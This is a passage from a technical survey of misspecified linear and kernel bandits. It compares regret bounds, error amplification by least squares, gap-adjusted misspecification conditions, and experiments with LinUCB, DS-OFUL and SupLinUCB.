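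*Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) covers rewards that an adversary can change in every round, so the best linear approximation can change in every round too. The action sets are still drawn from a fixed distribution. If the learner knows ε, it adds ε/√d to the algorithm's exploration parameter, which is d/√t without model error, and lowers the learning rate to match. With d = 25 and ε = 0.01, ε/√d exceeds d/√t only after about 156 million rounds. If ε is unknown, a general conversion achieves almost the same regret, with extra logarithmic factors.

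None of these methods measures the learner's loss, so the 2025 lower bound for identifying near-best actions still applies to a learner that must certify its choices.

The table gives the bounds without constants. K is the number of actions available in each round, and k is the size of a fixed action set.

| Method | Actions and contexts | Must know ε? | How ε measures the error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
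| Linearity test (Ghosh and colleagues) | Fixed set | No | Needs errors to be widespread | d√n if linear; otherwise √(kn) plus a small fraction of n |
| Phased elimination (Lattimore and colleagues) | Fixed set | No | Maximum | √(dn·log(nk)) + εn√d·log n |
| Phased elimination, wider threshold | Fixed set | Yes | Maximum | √(dn·log(nk)) + εn√d |
| LinUCB with corrected bonus | Changing sets | Yes | Maximum | d√n·log n + εn√(d·log n) |
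| SquareCB (Foster and Rakhlin) | K per round, any contexts | Yes | Maximum | √(dKn·log(n/d)) + εn√K |
| Copies with a master (Foster and colleagues) | Changing sets, fixed in advance | No | Average over rounds of each round's maximum | d√n·log n + εn√d |
| Safe-FALCON (Krishnamurthy and colleagues) | K per round, random contexts | No | Average over contexts and actions played | Regret of FALCON+ with a correct model, plus εn√K |

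## Feature sets and estimators that amplify the error less

The √d in these guarantees reflects the worst feature set, and many feature sets are much easier. Suppose 100,000 articles fall into 100 topics, and each feature indicates one topic. The linear model then predicts a single reward for each topic. With ε = 0.01, rewards within a topic differ by at most 0.02, so the learner can query one article per topic and use its reward for the rest. After these 100 queries, every prediction is within 2ε of the true reward. The general guarantee for 100 features is an error of at most 15ε after 630 queries.

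### How far predictions can grow away from the sampled actions

Lattimore and colleagues defined a number that captures this difference. Let Φ be the table of features, with one row per action. Choose a set C of q actions to query, and look for coefficients v whose predictions are small on C but large at some other action. The number is

λ_q(Φ) = min over C of max over v of (largest |⟨a, v⟩| over all actions) / (largest |⟨a, v⟩| over C).

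In the topic example, λ₁₀₀ is 1, its lowest possible value, because any linear function takes the same values on the 100 queried articles as on the whole catalogue.

Suppose the learner queries the best C and picks any coefficients that fit the answers to within ε. The best coefficients θ also fit them to within ε, so the two sets of predictions differ by at most 2ε on C and by at most 2ελ_q anywhere. The learner's predictions are therefore all within ε(1 + 2λ_q) of the true reward.

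No method with q queries can do much better. For any set C of q queried actions, there are coefficients v whose predictions lie between −1 and 1 on C and equal exactly λ_q at some action b. Suppose every queried reward is 0. The true reward of b could then be ε(1 + λ_q), because the coefficients εv predict that reward and the rewards on C to within ε. By symmetry, it could also be −ε(1 + λ_q), so any prediction for b could be off by at least ε(1 + λ_q). The smallest error that q noiseless queries can guarantee therefore lies between ε(1 + λ_q) and ε(1 + 2λ_q).

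For the Kerdock features, which hide one good action among 524,288, λ_q is exactly 32 for every q from 1,024 to 524,287, so queries beyond the first 1,024 don't lower it until the learner has tried every action. Querying one group of 1,024 perpendicular vectors is enough to reach 32. If C leaves out even one action a*, the coefficients 32a* predict 32 at a* and at most 1 in absolute value on C, so λ_q can't be lower.

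At the other extreme, λ_q is 1 whenever every feature vector is a weighted average of the q queried ones, because a linear function cannot exceed its largest value on them. Yang and Wang built a reinforcement learning method on this assumption in 2019. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the assumption requires one queried action for each corner of the feature vectors' convex hull, and the number of corners can be much larger than d.

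The lower bound applies to a learner that must estimate every reward. A learner that only has to find a good action may need less, and Lattimore and colleagues had no matching lower bound for that task.

### The Lebesgue constant

λ_q limits every method, while the Lebesgue constant belongs to one particular method with one particular set of samples. If every sampled value moves by at most 1, the Lebesgue constant is the furthest that any prediction can move. For least squares, this is the sum that the √d bound replaces with the square root of the leverage.

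The Lebesgue constant depends strongly on where the samples are. *Randomized least-squares with minimal oversampling and interpolation in general spaces* (Dolbeault and Chkifa, 2023) illustrates this with polynomials. Suppose each action is a price x, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with features 1, x, x², …, x²⁰. Fitting the 21 coefficients to samples at 21 equally spaced prices gives a Lebesgue constant of about 11,000. With samples at the 21 Chebyshev points, which are closer together near the two ends, the constant is about 2.9, below √21 ≈ 4.6.

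For arbitrary features, choosing the d actions whose feature vectors have the largest determinant keeps the constant at or below d. Dolbeault and Chkifa also show what a few more samples buy. Weighted least squares on r(d − 1) suitable actions has an error of at most

ε(1 + √d/(1 − 1/√r)).

With d = 100 and 198 queries, the error bound is about 35ε, or 0.35 for ε = 0.01. This is far smaller than the bound of Krieg and colleagues for almost the same number of queries, but the design with 630 queries guarantees an even smaller error.

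When the learner's data are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, least squares approaches a fixed linear map P as the data accumulate. P is the projection onto linear functions under that distribution. The deviations Δ from the linear model shift the predictions by PΔ, which in the worst case is exactly the Lebesgue constant Λ times ε. For the least favourable deviations, the total error is between (Λ − 1)ε and (Λ + 1)ε. Davide Maran and Csaba Szepesvári identified Λ as the exact factor for least squares on random data in *Beyond Least Squares* (2025). Their later paper, *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, reports that result and adds that the dependence on Λ results from minimising squared loss.

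Suppose rewards depend on the time of day, the features are sines and cosines of increasing frequency, and the data are spread evenly over the 24 hours. Every time of day then has leverage exactly d, so the leverage argument bounds the amplification Λ by √d. But an error at one time affects the prediction at another roughly in inverse proportion to the time between them, so the total effect grows only logarithmically with d. Λ is about 2.9 with 101 features and about 3.8 with 1,001 features, for which √d is about 32.

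The amplification factor affects whether a richer model helps. With a factor of √d, where d is the number of features, the guarantee includes a loss of order ε√d. If the approximation error ε falls only like 1/√d as the learner adds features, this loss never improves. If ε falls more slowly, the guarantee gets worse with every added feature, even with unlimited data. With a logarithmic factor, the added features still help.

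Polynomials on evenly spread data amplify the error more. The leverage at the two ends is d², and Λ grows like √d. *Some New Asymptotic Theory for Least Squares Series* (2012) makes a similar comparison and finds that some families of features have factors that grow at most like log d, while Legendre polynomials, which span the same functions as 1, x, x² and so on, do not behave well in general. But these are worst cases over the true function. In an example with data on men of prime age, the same paper found that polynomials did about as well as splines, which are curves made of short polynomial pieces.

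### Kernel methods

A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two actions are. Kernel regression is a linear model with infinitely many features, φ₁, φ₂, …, and a penalty τ that limits how much the fit can use them. Each feature φᵢ has an eigenvalue μᵢ, and the regression keeps a fraction hᵢ = μᵢ/(τ + μᵢ) of that feature's contribution. The sum of these fractions is the effective dimension, d_eff, which is close to d for an ordinary linear model with d features and a tiny penalty.

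If the features are bounded by 1, the Lebesgue constant of this regression is at most √d_eff. The penalty also distorts the fit. Lowering τ reduces this distortion but increases d_eff and therefore the bound on the model error.

Maran and Szepesvári showed that the dilemma often disappears. Consider a regression that keeps the first i features in full and drops the rest. For sines and cosines, its Lebesgue constant grows like log i. If the eigenvalues fall steadily, the fractions hᵢ also fall steadily, and the kernel regression is then a weighted average of such sharp cutoffs, with weights hᵢ − hᵢ₊₁ that add up to at most 1. An average of logarithms is still logarithmic, and the result is

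Λ ≤ constant × log(e + κ/τ),

where κ is a bound on the kernel's values and e is the base of the natural logarithm.

The Lebesgue constant can be much smaller than the square root of the effective dimension. The Matérn kernels are a standard family with a smoothness parameter ν, and the roughest one in common use has ν = 1/2. Its periodic version has eigenvalues proportional to 1/(1 + n²) at frequency n. With proportionality constant 1 and τ = 0.0001, the effective dimension is about 314 and its square root is about 18. For this kernel, the influence of one action's error on another prediction is never negative, and the influences on each prediction sum to 1/(1 + τ). The Lebesgue constant is therefore just below 1, so the estimator cannot amplify the model errors.

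The logarithmic bound needs three conditions:

- the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution;
- cutting off the features at any point gives a Lebesgue constant that grows at most logarithmically, as with sines and cosines on evenly spread data;
- the eigenvalues do not increase along the sequence of features.

Periodic kernels meet the second condition when the data are uniform. The kernels practitioners use most, such as the squared-exponential, Matérn and Wendland kernels, may not meet it on a bounded range of actions, because their features there need not be sines and cosines.

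Maran and Szepesvári suggest replacing such a kernel with a periodic one, made by adding up copies of it shifted by multiples of a fixed period. If the period is long compared with the range of actions, the two kernels are nearly the same over that range. However, the features are sines and cosines only if the data cover the whole period evenly. A learner that can only sample actions in a small part of the period cannot achieve this, so the suggestion works best when the learner can also sample outside the range of interest.

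A violation of the third condition is easier to fix. If the eigenvalues sometimes increase but stay below a constant times i⁻ˢ for some s > 0, the learner can replace each one with the maximum of that eigenvalue and all later ones. The new sequence never increases and satisfies the same bound, and no function becomes more complex under the new kernel.

This repair does not work for some kernels. Maran and Szepesvári constructed one whose only nonzero eigenvalues are near the powers of two, and its Lebesgue constant repeatedly reaches the order of √d_eff as τ shrinks. Filling the gaps between these eigenvalues would smooth the spectrum but make the effective dimension grow exponentially.

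The guarantee also weakens quickly when an action has several coordinates. For a product of m one-dimensional periodic kernels, the bound is of order log^(2m−1)(e + κᵐ/τ). With κ = 1 and τ = 0.0001, this is about 9 for one coordinate, 780 for two and 480 million for five, ignoring constants. The older bound √d_eff is at most 100 in all three cases, because d_eff cannot exceed κᵐ/τ. With several coordinates, the new bound is smaller than the older one only when the penalty τ is much smaller.

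### Splitting the domain in online learning

Everything about kernels so far assumes that the learner does not choose its data. A learner that tries to earn rewards concentrates on good actions, and its data no longer come from one fixed distribution. The counterpart of the dimension is then the maximum information gain γₙ, which measures how much n plays can reveal about the reward function. For a linear model it is about d, up to a logarithm. Bogunovic and Krause proved in 2021 that an optimistic algorithm with an enlarged bonus has regret of order

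γₙ√n + εn√γₙ,

up to logarithms. For Matérn kernels γₙ grows like n^(m/(m+2ν)), so the loss per round from model error rises as the learner collects more data. With m = 2 coordinates, ν = 1 and a million rounds, γₙ is about 1,000, and an error of ε = 0.01 can become a loss of 0.32 per round.

Maran and Szepesvári removed the factor √γₙ by adapting a 2020 algorithm of Janz and colleagues. The algorithm divides the actions into cubes, fits a separate regression in each, and plays the action with the highest estimate plus bonus in any cube. When a cube of side ρ has received ρ⁻ᵇ plays, for a fixed b, the algorithm splits it into 2ᵐ smaller cubes and fits a new regression in each. With b = 2, a cube of side 1/8 splits after 64 plays. The bonus contains ε times the square root of the number of plays in the cube, so the learner has to know ε.

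Errors in one cube cannot affect predictions in another. What remains is the amplification within a cube, and the size of the cubes keeps it small. The analysis assumes that, on a cube of side ρ, the i-th eigenvalue is at most a constant times ραi⁻ˢ, where the exponent α depends on the kernel. (Here ρα stands for ρ to the power α.) Setting b = α means that a cube never holds many more than ρ to the power −α plays. The number of plays times the eigenvalue is then at most a constant times i⁻ˢ, whatever the size of the cube. For s above 1, the effective dimension in each cube stays bounded, and so does its square root. The total regret is of order

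√(γₙn) + εn,

again up to logarithms. In the example with a million rounds, the loss per round from model error falls from 0.32 to 0.01, and the loss from learning falls from 1 to 0.03.

Besides the eigenvalue condition, the theorem needs features that stay bounded when the domain is restricted to a smaller cube. Ordinary Matérn kernels meet both conditions, with α = 2ν, so the online result covers kernels that the logarithmic bound does not. The result is consistent with the lower bounds. A linear model is a kernel method with γₙ of about d, so the factor √γₙ cannot be improved for general kernels. The Kerdock features have nearly perpendicular actions, so grouping actions does not make the problem simpler within any group.

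Learning a function of many variables also remains slow. With 20 coordinates and ν = 1, the first term is still about 0.53 per round after a million rounds.

### Replacing squared loss

Squared loss can cause much of the amplification, as the polynomial example shows. If the learner has queried 100,000 evenly spaced prices without noise and uses 101 polynomial features, least squares can be off by about 17ε. If the learner instead fits the same data by choosing the coefficients that minimise the largest error on the sampled prices, no prediction is off by more than about 3.2ε. This follows from the argument behind λ_q, because a polynomial of degree 100 cannot grow by more than about 11% between such closely spaced points. For the Kerdock features, λ_q is 32 and changing the loss cannot help.

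Minimising the largest error works badly with noisy data, because a single bad measurement can determine the fit. With noise of scale 1, the learner would need about 10,000 plays at each price to reduce the noise in the average measurement to 0.01. Least squares avoids this by averaging the noise across prices.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) studied a way to keep the pooling when a learner trains on one distribution of inputs and is tested on another. If the model is wrong, least squares can amplify the squared error by the density ratio, which is the largest factor by which any input becomes more common at test time. Suppose the true function is zero and the learner has two candidates. One predicts 0.01 everywhere. The other predicts 0 on 99% of the training inputs and 0.099 on the remaining 1%. Their average squared errors in training are 0.0001 and 0.000098, so least squares picks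 the second. If all the test inputs come from the rare 1%, the density ratio is 100 and the second candidate's error is 0.099, about ten times the first's.

The remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares two candidates only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a few times ε. On those inputs, a candidate that is within ε of the truth everywhere is closer to the truth than the other, so it wins each comparison. In the example, the two candidates differ by 0.089 on the rare inputs and by 0.01 elsewhere, so only the rare inputs count and the first candidate wins easily. With this method, the density ratio affects how much data the learner needs but does not multiply ε.

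This controls the average squared error on the test distribution. The lower bounds for bandits still apply, because an action the learner has never played has an infinite density ratio. If the learner plays k actions equally often, each action's density ratio is k, and the learner needs about as much data as it would without features.

Squared loss has another weakness, even when the test inputs come from the training distribution. Suppose the learner wants a small average absolute error, the average distance between its predictions and the true means. The true means are again zero. One candidate is exact on 99% of the inputs and off by 1 on the rest, so its average absolute error is 0.01. Another is off by 0.05 everywhere. Minimizing squared loss selects the second, because its average squared error is 0.0025 against 0.01, although its average absolute error is five times larger. Li, Han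 and Jun (2026) proved in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* that when the best achievable average absolute error is e, minimizing squared loss can give ½√e, even without noise and with unlimited data.

They analysed a method that Baraud and Maillard proposed in 2025. It pits each candidate f against every other candidate h. At an input x with observed response Y, the challenger h bets on whether the response is above or below f(x), depending on which side of f(x) its own prediction lies. Its payoff is

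(Y − f(x)) × sign(h(x) − f(x)).

The method picks the candidate whose strongest challenger has the smallest average payoff. In the example, the rival has an average payoff of 0.049 against the constant candidate, while the constant candidate has an average payoff of only 0.01 against the rival. The method therefore picks the rival, which has an average error of 0.01.

The two payoffs add up to 0.059, exactly the average distance between the two candidates. The payoffs add up to the distance for any pair, which leads to the main guarantee. Let f₀ be the best candidate, with average error e. No challenger's payoff against f₀ exceeds e, so the strongest challenger's payoff against the selected candidate is also at most e. The distance between f₀ and the selected candidate is therefore at most 2e, and the selected candidate's average error is at most 3e, plus a term that vanishes with more data.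 Li, Han and Jun also proved that no method that must return one of the candidates can guarantee a factor below 3 uniformly over all data distributions.

The guarantee concerns the average error and does not directly affect the √d factor. If every error of the best linear model is at most ε, least squares already keeps the average error at about ε, with no factor of d. Sign betting helps most when a model fits well on most inputs and badly on a few. A small average error only weakly limits the loss from decisions. A learner that picks the highest-scoring of N candidates, each with the same distribution as the training inputs, loses at most N times the average error. With ten articles per page and an average error of 0.03, this bound is 0.3.

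Switching to another common loss function does not solve the problem. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows that mean absolute error is a better target than mean squared error for controlling a learned policy's loss, and that cross-entropy loss functions align better with mean absolute error. But Li, Han and Jun found that log loss, the binary form of cross-entropy, can also turn a best average error of e into ½√e when the model is wrong. Without a limit that keeps predictions away from 0 and 1, the error can stay large even as e goes to zero.

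### Sparse models

A model is sparse if only s of its d coefficients are nonzero, for instance because only three of a hundred article features matter. Lattimore and colleagues were only modestly optimistic that sparsity would reduce the amplification, since it helps little even when the linear model is exact. Dong and Yang studied the question in *Does sparsity help in learning misspecified linear bandits?* (2023). According to *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, they improved the √d factor under sparsity.

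This improvement is possible because two s-sparse models differ in at most 2s coefficients. Let ε now be the error of the best s-sparse model, and suppose the learner queries an optimal design for every set of 2s features. If two s-sparse models both fit the sampled rewards to within ε, their predictions differ by at most 2ε√(2s) anywhere. The best model is one that fits this well, so the predictions of any other such model are within ε(1 + 2√(2s)) of the truth, a bound that does not depend on d.

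The smaller error requires many more queries. With d = 100, the general guarantee of 15ε takes 630 queries. With s = 1, there are 4,950 pairs of features and at most three actions in each design, so 14,850 queries guarantee an error of 3.8ε. With s = 2, guaranteeing an error of 5ε takes 39 million queries. The learner must also search all the sparse models for one that fits. If the s relevant features are themselves a hard set, such as the Kerdock features, a factor of √s remains even for a learner that knows which features matter.

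## Model errors that are small near the best action

Most of the guarantees so far measure the model's error by ε, which gives errors at the best action and at a very poor action the same weight. Suppose the best article on a site has a click rate of 5%, and the model predicts 1% for an article whose true rate is 0.1%. The prediction is ten times the true rate, but the learner still ranks the best article first.

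### The same ε in two arrangements

In this example, each of three actions has a single feature, equal to 1 for action A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. The table shows three possible sets of mean rewards.

| Problem | A | B | C | ε | LinUCB's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: errors at the two worse actions | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2: errors at the two best actions | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
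| 3: large errors at the two worse actions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the first two problems, the best coefficient is 1, which predicts 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. In problem 1, these predictions are exact for A and off by 0.1 for B and C. In problem 2, they are off by 0.1 for A and B, which is enough to make the model rank A above B even though B is better.

LinUCB plays A in every round of all three problems. Each action has one positive feature, and LinUCB scores an action by multiplying its feature by a number that is the same for every action. That number stays positive here, so A, which has the largest feature, always scores highest. The bonus that corrects for ε does not help in problem 2, because it is also proportional to the feature. Over a million rounds of problem 2, LinUCB loses 100,000, while an algorithm that ignores the features would lose a few hundred, up to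 constants. In problem 3 the error is larger than the gap of 0.4 between the two best actions, but LinUCB loses nothing because A is the best action.

### Errors proportional to the gap

In 2023 Liu and colleagues replaced ε with a condition that becomes stricter towards the best action. A linear function f satisfies gap-adjusted misspecification with parameter ρ, a number below 1, if for every action a

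|f(a) − μ(a)| ≤ ρ·(μ* − μ(a)).

With ρ = 0.1, the model may be off by 0.05 at an action that is 0.5 below the best, and by 0.001 at an action that is 0.01 below. It must be exact at the best action, so f and μ have the same best actions and maximum. A weaker version of the condition lets the whole model also be off by a constant, which the learner can fit by adding a feature that always equals 1.

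Problem 1 satisfies the condition with ρ = 0.5, because B has an error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.2. Problems 2 and 3 do not satisfy it for any ρ below 1.

Liu and colleagues proved that LinUCB has regret of order √n, with no term proportional to n, when the action set is fixed and ρ is small enough. The proof bounds the effect of model error in terms of the regret itself.

The first step assumes that the coefficients θ of f lie in the confidence ellipsoid. By the usual argument, the predicted value of the chosen action Xₜ is then at most 2β·w(Xₜ) below that of the best action. The true regret rₜ can exceed this predicted gap only by the model error at Xₜ, which is at most ρrₜ. So rₜ ≤ 2β·w(Xₜ) + ρrₜ, and therefore

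rₜ ≤ 2β·w(Xₜ)/(1 − ρ).

The second step shows that θ stays in the ellipsoid. Model error moves the centre of the ellipsoid, and the squared distance, in the units of β², is at most

d·(Δ₁² + … + Δₜ²) ≤ dρ²·(r₁² + … + rₜ²).

A learner that makes few mistakes therefore collects little misleading data. By the first step, the squared regrets add up to at most 4β²/(1 − ρ)² times the sum of the w², which is at most 2dL with L = log(1 + n/d), if λ = 1 and no feature vector is longer than 1. The centre moves by at most

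β·dρ√(8L)/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is below 1/(8d√L), this is little more than a third of β, and a radius a constant factor larger than the noise requires covers both. The argument avoids circularity because the radius in each round depends only on regret from earlier rounds. If the fraction exceeded 1, any valid radius from this argument would have to grow exponentially with time.

"Unmodified" LinUCB here means the usual rule with a larger constant. In the theorem, the confidence radius is nearly three times what the noise alone requires.

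The factor d in the second step is avoidable. By the projection bound of Zanette and colleagues, the squared distance is at most Δ₁² + … + Δₜ². With this bound, the same proof works for ρ up to about 1/(8√(dL)).

### How much error the condition allows

The tolerated errors are small. With d = 100 and a million rounds, the condition of Liu and colleagues requires ρ below 0.0004, so the model could be off by only 0.0002 for an action 0.5 below the best. The projection bound raises this limit to 0.002. Liu and colleagues conclude that LinUCB can tolerate a constant level of error in most practical cases, because 1/√(log n) is still 0.19 when n is a trillion, but this leaves out the factor 8d.

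The simulation is too small to test these limits. It uses one nonlinear function of a single variable, with ten rounds of uniform sampling followed by 100 rounds of LinUCB. Regret grows only during the first ten rounds. Because there is only one feature, the experiment cannot test how the tolerance depends on d.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) removed the dependence on n by switching to phased elimination with a wider threshold. This algorithm tolerates ρ up to 1/(16√d), or about 0.006 for 100 features. LinUCB keeps all its data in one regression, including rewards from early rounds when it played bad actions with large errors. Phased elimination refits on the current episode only, and by then it has dropped the worst actions. After an episode of m plays, the remaining actions are within order √(d·log(nk)/m) of the best, so their model errors are at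 most ρ times that. Least squares can multiply those errors by about √(2d), but if ρ is of order 1/√d, the result is no larger than the error from noise. Both shrink from one episode to the next.

The regret is of order √(dn·log(kn)). If every other action is at least Δ worse than the best, the regret improves to order (log n)/Δ, ignoring the dependence on d. The algorithm changes its plan only about log n times, which suits a site that updates its system once a day.

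Liu and colleagues conjectured that some algorithm could handle any ρ below 1, with regret of order √n/(1 − ρ). The hidden-action problems rule this out unless the bound omits a factor exponential in d. With the Kerdock features and a hidden action worth 1, the linear model is exact at that action and off by at most 1/32 elsewhere, where the gap is 1. So ρ is 1/32, or 1/√d, yet the search takes as long as before. With random vectors and ρ = 0.5, the search length grows exponentially with d. The tolerance of 1/(16√d) is therefore within a factor of 16 of the limit, at least for the Kerdock features.

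Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, reached the subject from another direction. (The first author is a different Liu.) They studied rewards that an adversary corrupts, where C is the total corruption of the rewards the learner actually receives. The best possible regret is then of order d√n + dC, up to logarithms. Model error is a form of corruption, and under the gap-adjusted condition C is at most ρ times the regret. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

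regret ≤ d√n + dρ·regret,

so if ρ is at most 1/(2d) the regret is at most 2d√n. These algorithms need a bound on C as an input, so a complete proof takes more than this line. The reduction is general enough to cover linear MDPs, but it does not give the best tolerance for bandits. The paper therefore adds a specialised algorithm with a bound that it proves optimal.

### A uniform error compared with the smallest gap

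Weitong Zhang and colleagues took a simpler approach in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, keeping the uniform error ε and comparing it with Δ, the smallest nonzero gap between the best action and another one in any round. Their main finding is a threshold for ε at about Δ/√d, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and a smallest gap of 0.2, the threshold is about 0.02.

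They proved that, below the threshold, regret is of order d²/Δ with high probability and does not grow with n. The bound on expected regret still has a factor of log n, because it must also cover the rare runs where the high-probability bound fails.

Their algorithm, DS-OFUL, is LinUCB with one change. It adds a reward to the regression only if the uncertainty w of the action it played is at least a threshold Γ. Each recorded play reduces the uncertainty, so the number of recorded plays, N, is at most of order d/Γ², up to a logarithm, however long the run lasts. Model error adds ε√N to the radius. In a round that the algorithm does not record, w is below Γ, so the error contributes at most

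ε√N·Γ ≈ ε√d.

Noise contributes about √d·Γ. If Γ is about Δ/√d and ε is smaller than that, with enough margin for the logarithmic factors, the chosen action is less than Δ below the best. Only the best action is that close, so these rounds add no regret.

This protection depends on leaving data out, which is also why the rule Vial and colleagues describe succeeds on the two-dimensional example. The gap in that example is 0.5, so the threshold is about 0.35, yet LinUCB fails even with ε = 0.001 if the run is long enough.

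DS-OFUL needs Δ as an input to set Γ. Zhang and colleagues showed that SupLinUCB, an algorithm from 2011, achieves the same order of regret without either Δ or ε as an input. It keeps a separate regression for each level of precision, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In each round it starts at the coarsest level. If some available action is still more uncertain than that level allows, the algorithm plays it and adds the result to that level's regression. Otherwise it drops the actions that look clearly worse and moves to the next level. The algorithm keeps the best action as long as the accumulated model error stays below Δ.

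For a fixed action set, the threshold is a special case of the gap-adjusted condition. If every error is at most ε, then shifting the model by a constant to make it exact at the best action leaves every error at most 2ε. Each suboptimal action has a gap of at least Δ, so its error is at most 2ε/Δ times its gap, and the condition holds with ρ = 2ε/Δ. The 2025 phased elimination result then applies when ε is at most about Δ/(32√d).

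### What happens above the threshold, and the number of actions

Above the threshold, the lower bound depends on the number of actions, k. On the hard problems that Zhang and colleagues construct, any algorithm with sublinear regret on the whole family loses about Δ per round until the number of rounds is comparable to k. In longer runs, its regret is at least of order k·log n/Δ, up to logarithms. An algorithm that doesn't use the features can match this bound.

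This matters a lot when k is large but little when k is small. With Δ = 0.2 and a million rounds, k·log n/Δ is about 1,400 for 20 actions and 69 million for a million actions, so with a million actions the learner loses Δ in nearly every round. For 20 actions and 100 features, the guarantee below the threshold, d²/Δ, is 50,000, far more than 1,400, so a learner with so few actions may do better without the features even when the model is good.

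The claim that problems are learnable below Δ/√d and unlearnable above it also leaves out large constants. For d = 1,000, Δ = 0.2, a million actions and noise of scale 1, the DS-OFUL theorem requires ε below roughly Δ/25,000, while the lower bound applies only once ε reaches about Δ. The Kerdock features narrow this gap from above, since they are hard at ε = Δ/33.

### What the experiments found

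Zhang and colleagues' first experiment used 100 random actions with 16 features. Each action's mean reward was a linear function of its features, plus or minus 0.02 at random, and observed rewards had noise of scale 1. The smallest gap Δ was about 0.18, so Δ/√d was about 0.045. The table gives averages over 8 runs of 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds | Running time |
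|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 405 | 4.9 | 15 seconds |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.02 | 327 | 0 | 9 seconds |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.05 | 236 | 0 | 6 seconds |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.08 | 412 | 22 | 6 seconds |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 | 6 seconds |
| LinUCB with corrected bonus | 433 | 1.8 | over 7 hours |
| Linearity test | 832 | 43 | 13 seconds |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 | 32 seconds |

The best Γ is close to the predicted 0.045. If Γ is too large, the algorithm discards data it needs. At 0.08 and 0.13, the standard deviation across runs exceeded the mean.

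This result supports only limited conclusions. The algorithm worked, but the error of 0.02 is a few hundred times larger than the theorem permits for these values of d and Δ, so the proof does not cover this case. Plain LinUCB also lost only 0.005 per round at the end, a quarter of ε. Errors with random signs on 100 actions are an easy case because they mostly cancel in the regression.

The second experiment used photographs from the Asirra dataset. In each round the learner chose between a cat photo and a dog photo, each described by 512 features from a pretrained image network, and got a reward of 1 for choosing the cat. The gap is therefore 1 and the threshold about 0.044. To control the error, the researchers fitted a linear model to the whole dataset and kept only the images it predicted to within a chosen ε. At ε = 0.01 this left 3,791 of 25,000 images. Over a million rounds, DS-OFUL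 with Γ = 0.05 eventually did better than LinUCB. SupLinUCB's regret stopped growing but was much higher.

SupLinUCB's regret also stopped growing at ε = 0.1, more than twice the threshold, so real features can be easier than the worst case. At ε = 0.5 no setting of DS-OFUL did as well, although the fitted model still separates the remaining cats from the dogs. An algorithm can therefore fail to find a linear function that ranks every pair correctly even when one exists.

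### Rankings that no sampling can change

*Bad Values but Good Behavior*, by Banerjee and Gopalan, considers which rankings of the actions least squares can produce, regardless of the size of the model's error. One of its examples has two actions with features 3 and 1 and mean rewards 20 and 18. The best linear fit is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2. Without noise, data from the first action alone give a coefficient of 20/3 ≈ 6.7, data from the second alone give 18, and any mixture gives a value in between. These coefficients are all positive, so the first action always has the higher prediction, and a learner that picks the highest prediction always chooses the better action.

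With d features, the extreme fits are those that exactly match the rewards of d actions whose features are linearly independent. A 1996 linear algebra theorem shows that every weighted least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact fits. If two sets of coefficients both rank the best action first, so does any weighted average of them. The best action therefore ranks first under every sampling pattern if and only if it ranks first in every one of these exact fits. The paper calls the set of rewards with this property the robust region.

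Inside that region, with a small margin for noise, Banerjee and Gopalan proved regret of order d√n for LinUCB and of order √n for ε-greedy. In round t, ε-greedy plays a random action with exploration probability ε = 1/√t and otherwise plays the action with the highest prediction. A similar result holds for contexts drawn from a finite set.

These bounds depend on the margin δ, the amount by which every mean reward can change before the rewards leave the region, but not on the size of the model error. In the proof for ε-greedy with 100 actions and δ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of a wrong greedy choice falls below 1 only after about two billion rounds. The algorithm may well settle on the best action much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it.

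The paper also samples problems from such regions and runs ε-greedy on them to corroborate the theory. These experiments cannot show how common such problems are.

A model can predict rewards very poorly and still reliably identify the best action. Suppose there are two actions, and the model can represent only pairs of predicted rewards that differ by a small fixed amount, in either direction. Whatever the sampling proportions, least squares prefers the direction that matches the true order, because the other direction always leaves a larger squared error. The model therefore ranks the actions correctly unless their rewards are equal, however badly it misjudges the difference.

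The idea extends to problems with several steps, for a learner that collects data with a fixed policy and fits the Q-function backwards from the last step. This requires that whenever the fit at one step ranks the best action first in every state, the fit at the step before it does too.

### Checking the conditions in advance

A learner cannot tell beforehand from the features alone whether it is in one of these favourable cases, because problems 1, 2 and 3 have the same features.

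The learner's own data don't reveal the error at B either. In problem 2, LinUCB only plays A, observes an average reward of 0.9 and predicts 0.9, so the model fits the data perfectly. With noise of scale 1, measuring B to within a standard error of 0.05 takes 400 plays. Measuring three actions this precisely takes only 1,200 plays, but measuring 100,000 articles takes 40 million, after which the learner has a direct estimate of every reward and hardly needs the model. The 2025 lower bound for certifying near-best actions supports the same conclusion.

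The exact test for the robust region is even harder to run because it requires the true mean rewards. It can also involve fitting 17 trillion sets of actions when there are 100 actions and 10 features.

If a site once showed articles at random, it can fit the linear model to the records from that period and check whether the errors are smaller for popular articles. The result would be evidence about the features in general, but not about next week's articles.

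A learner who cannot check whether the condition holds can still use SupLinUCB, which needs neither Δ nor ε and benefits automatically if it does. Below the threshold, its regret stops growing. Above it, the loss per round is still of order ε√d, up to a logarithm, according to a 2021 analysis by Takemura and colleagues. However, in the experiment with 16 features, SupLinUCB's regret was about 340 higher than plain LinUCB's. DS-OFUL had lower regret than both with the right Γ, but with Γ = 0.13 its regret was more than four times LinUCB's.

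## Exponential lower bounds when values are approximately linear

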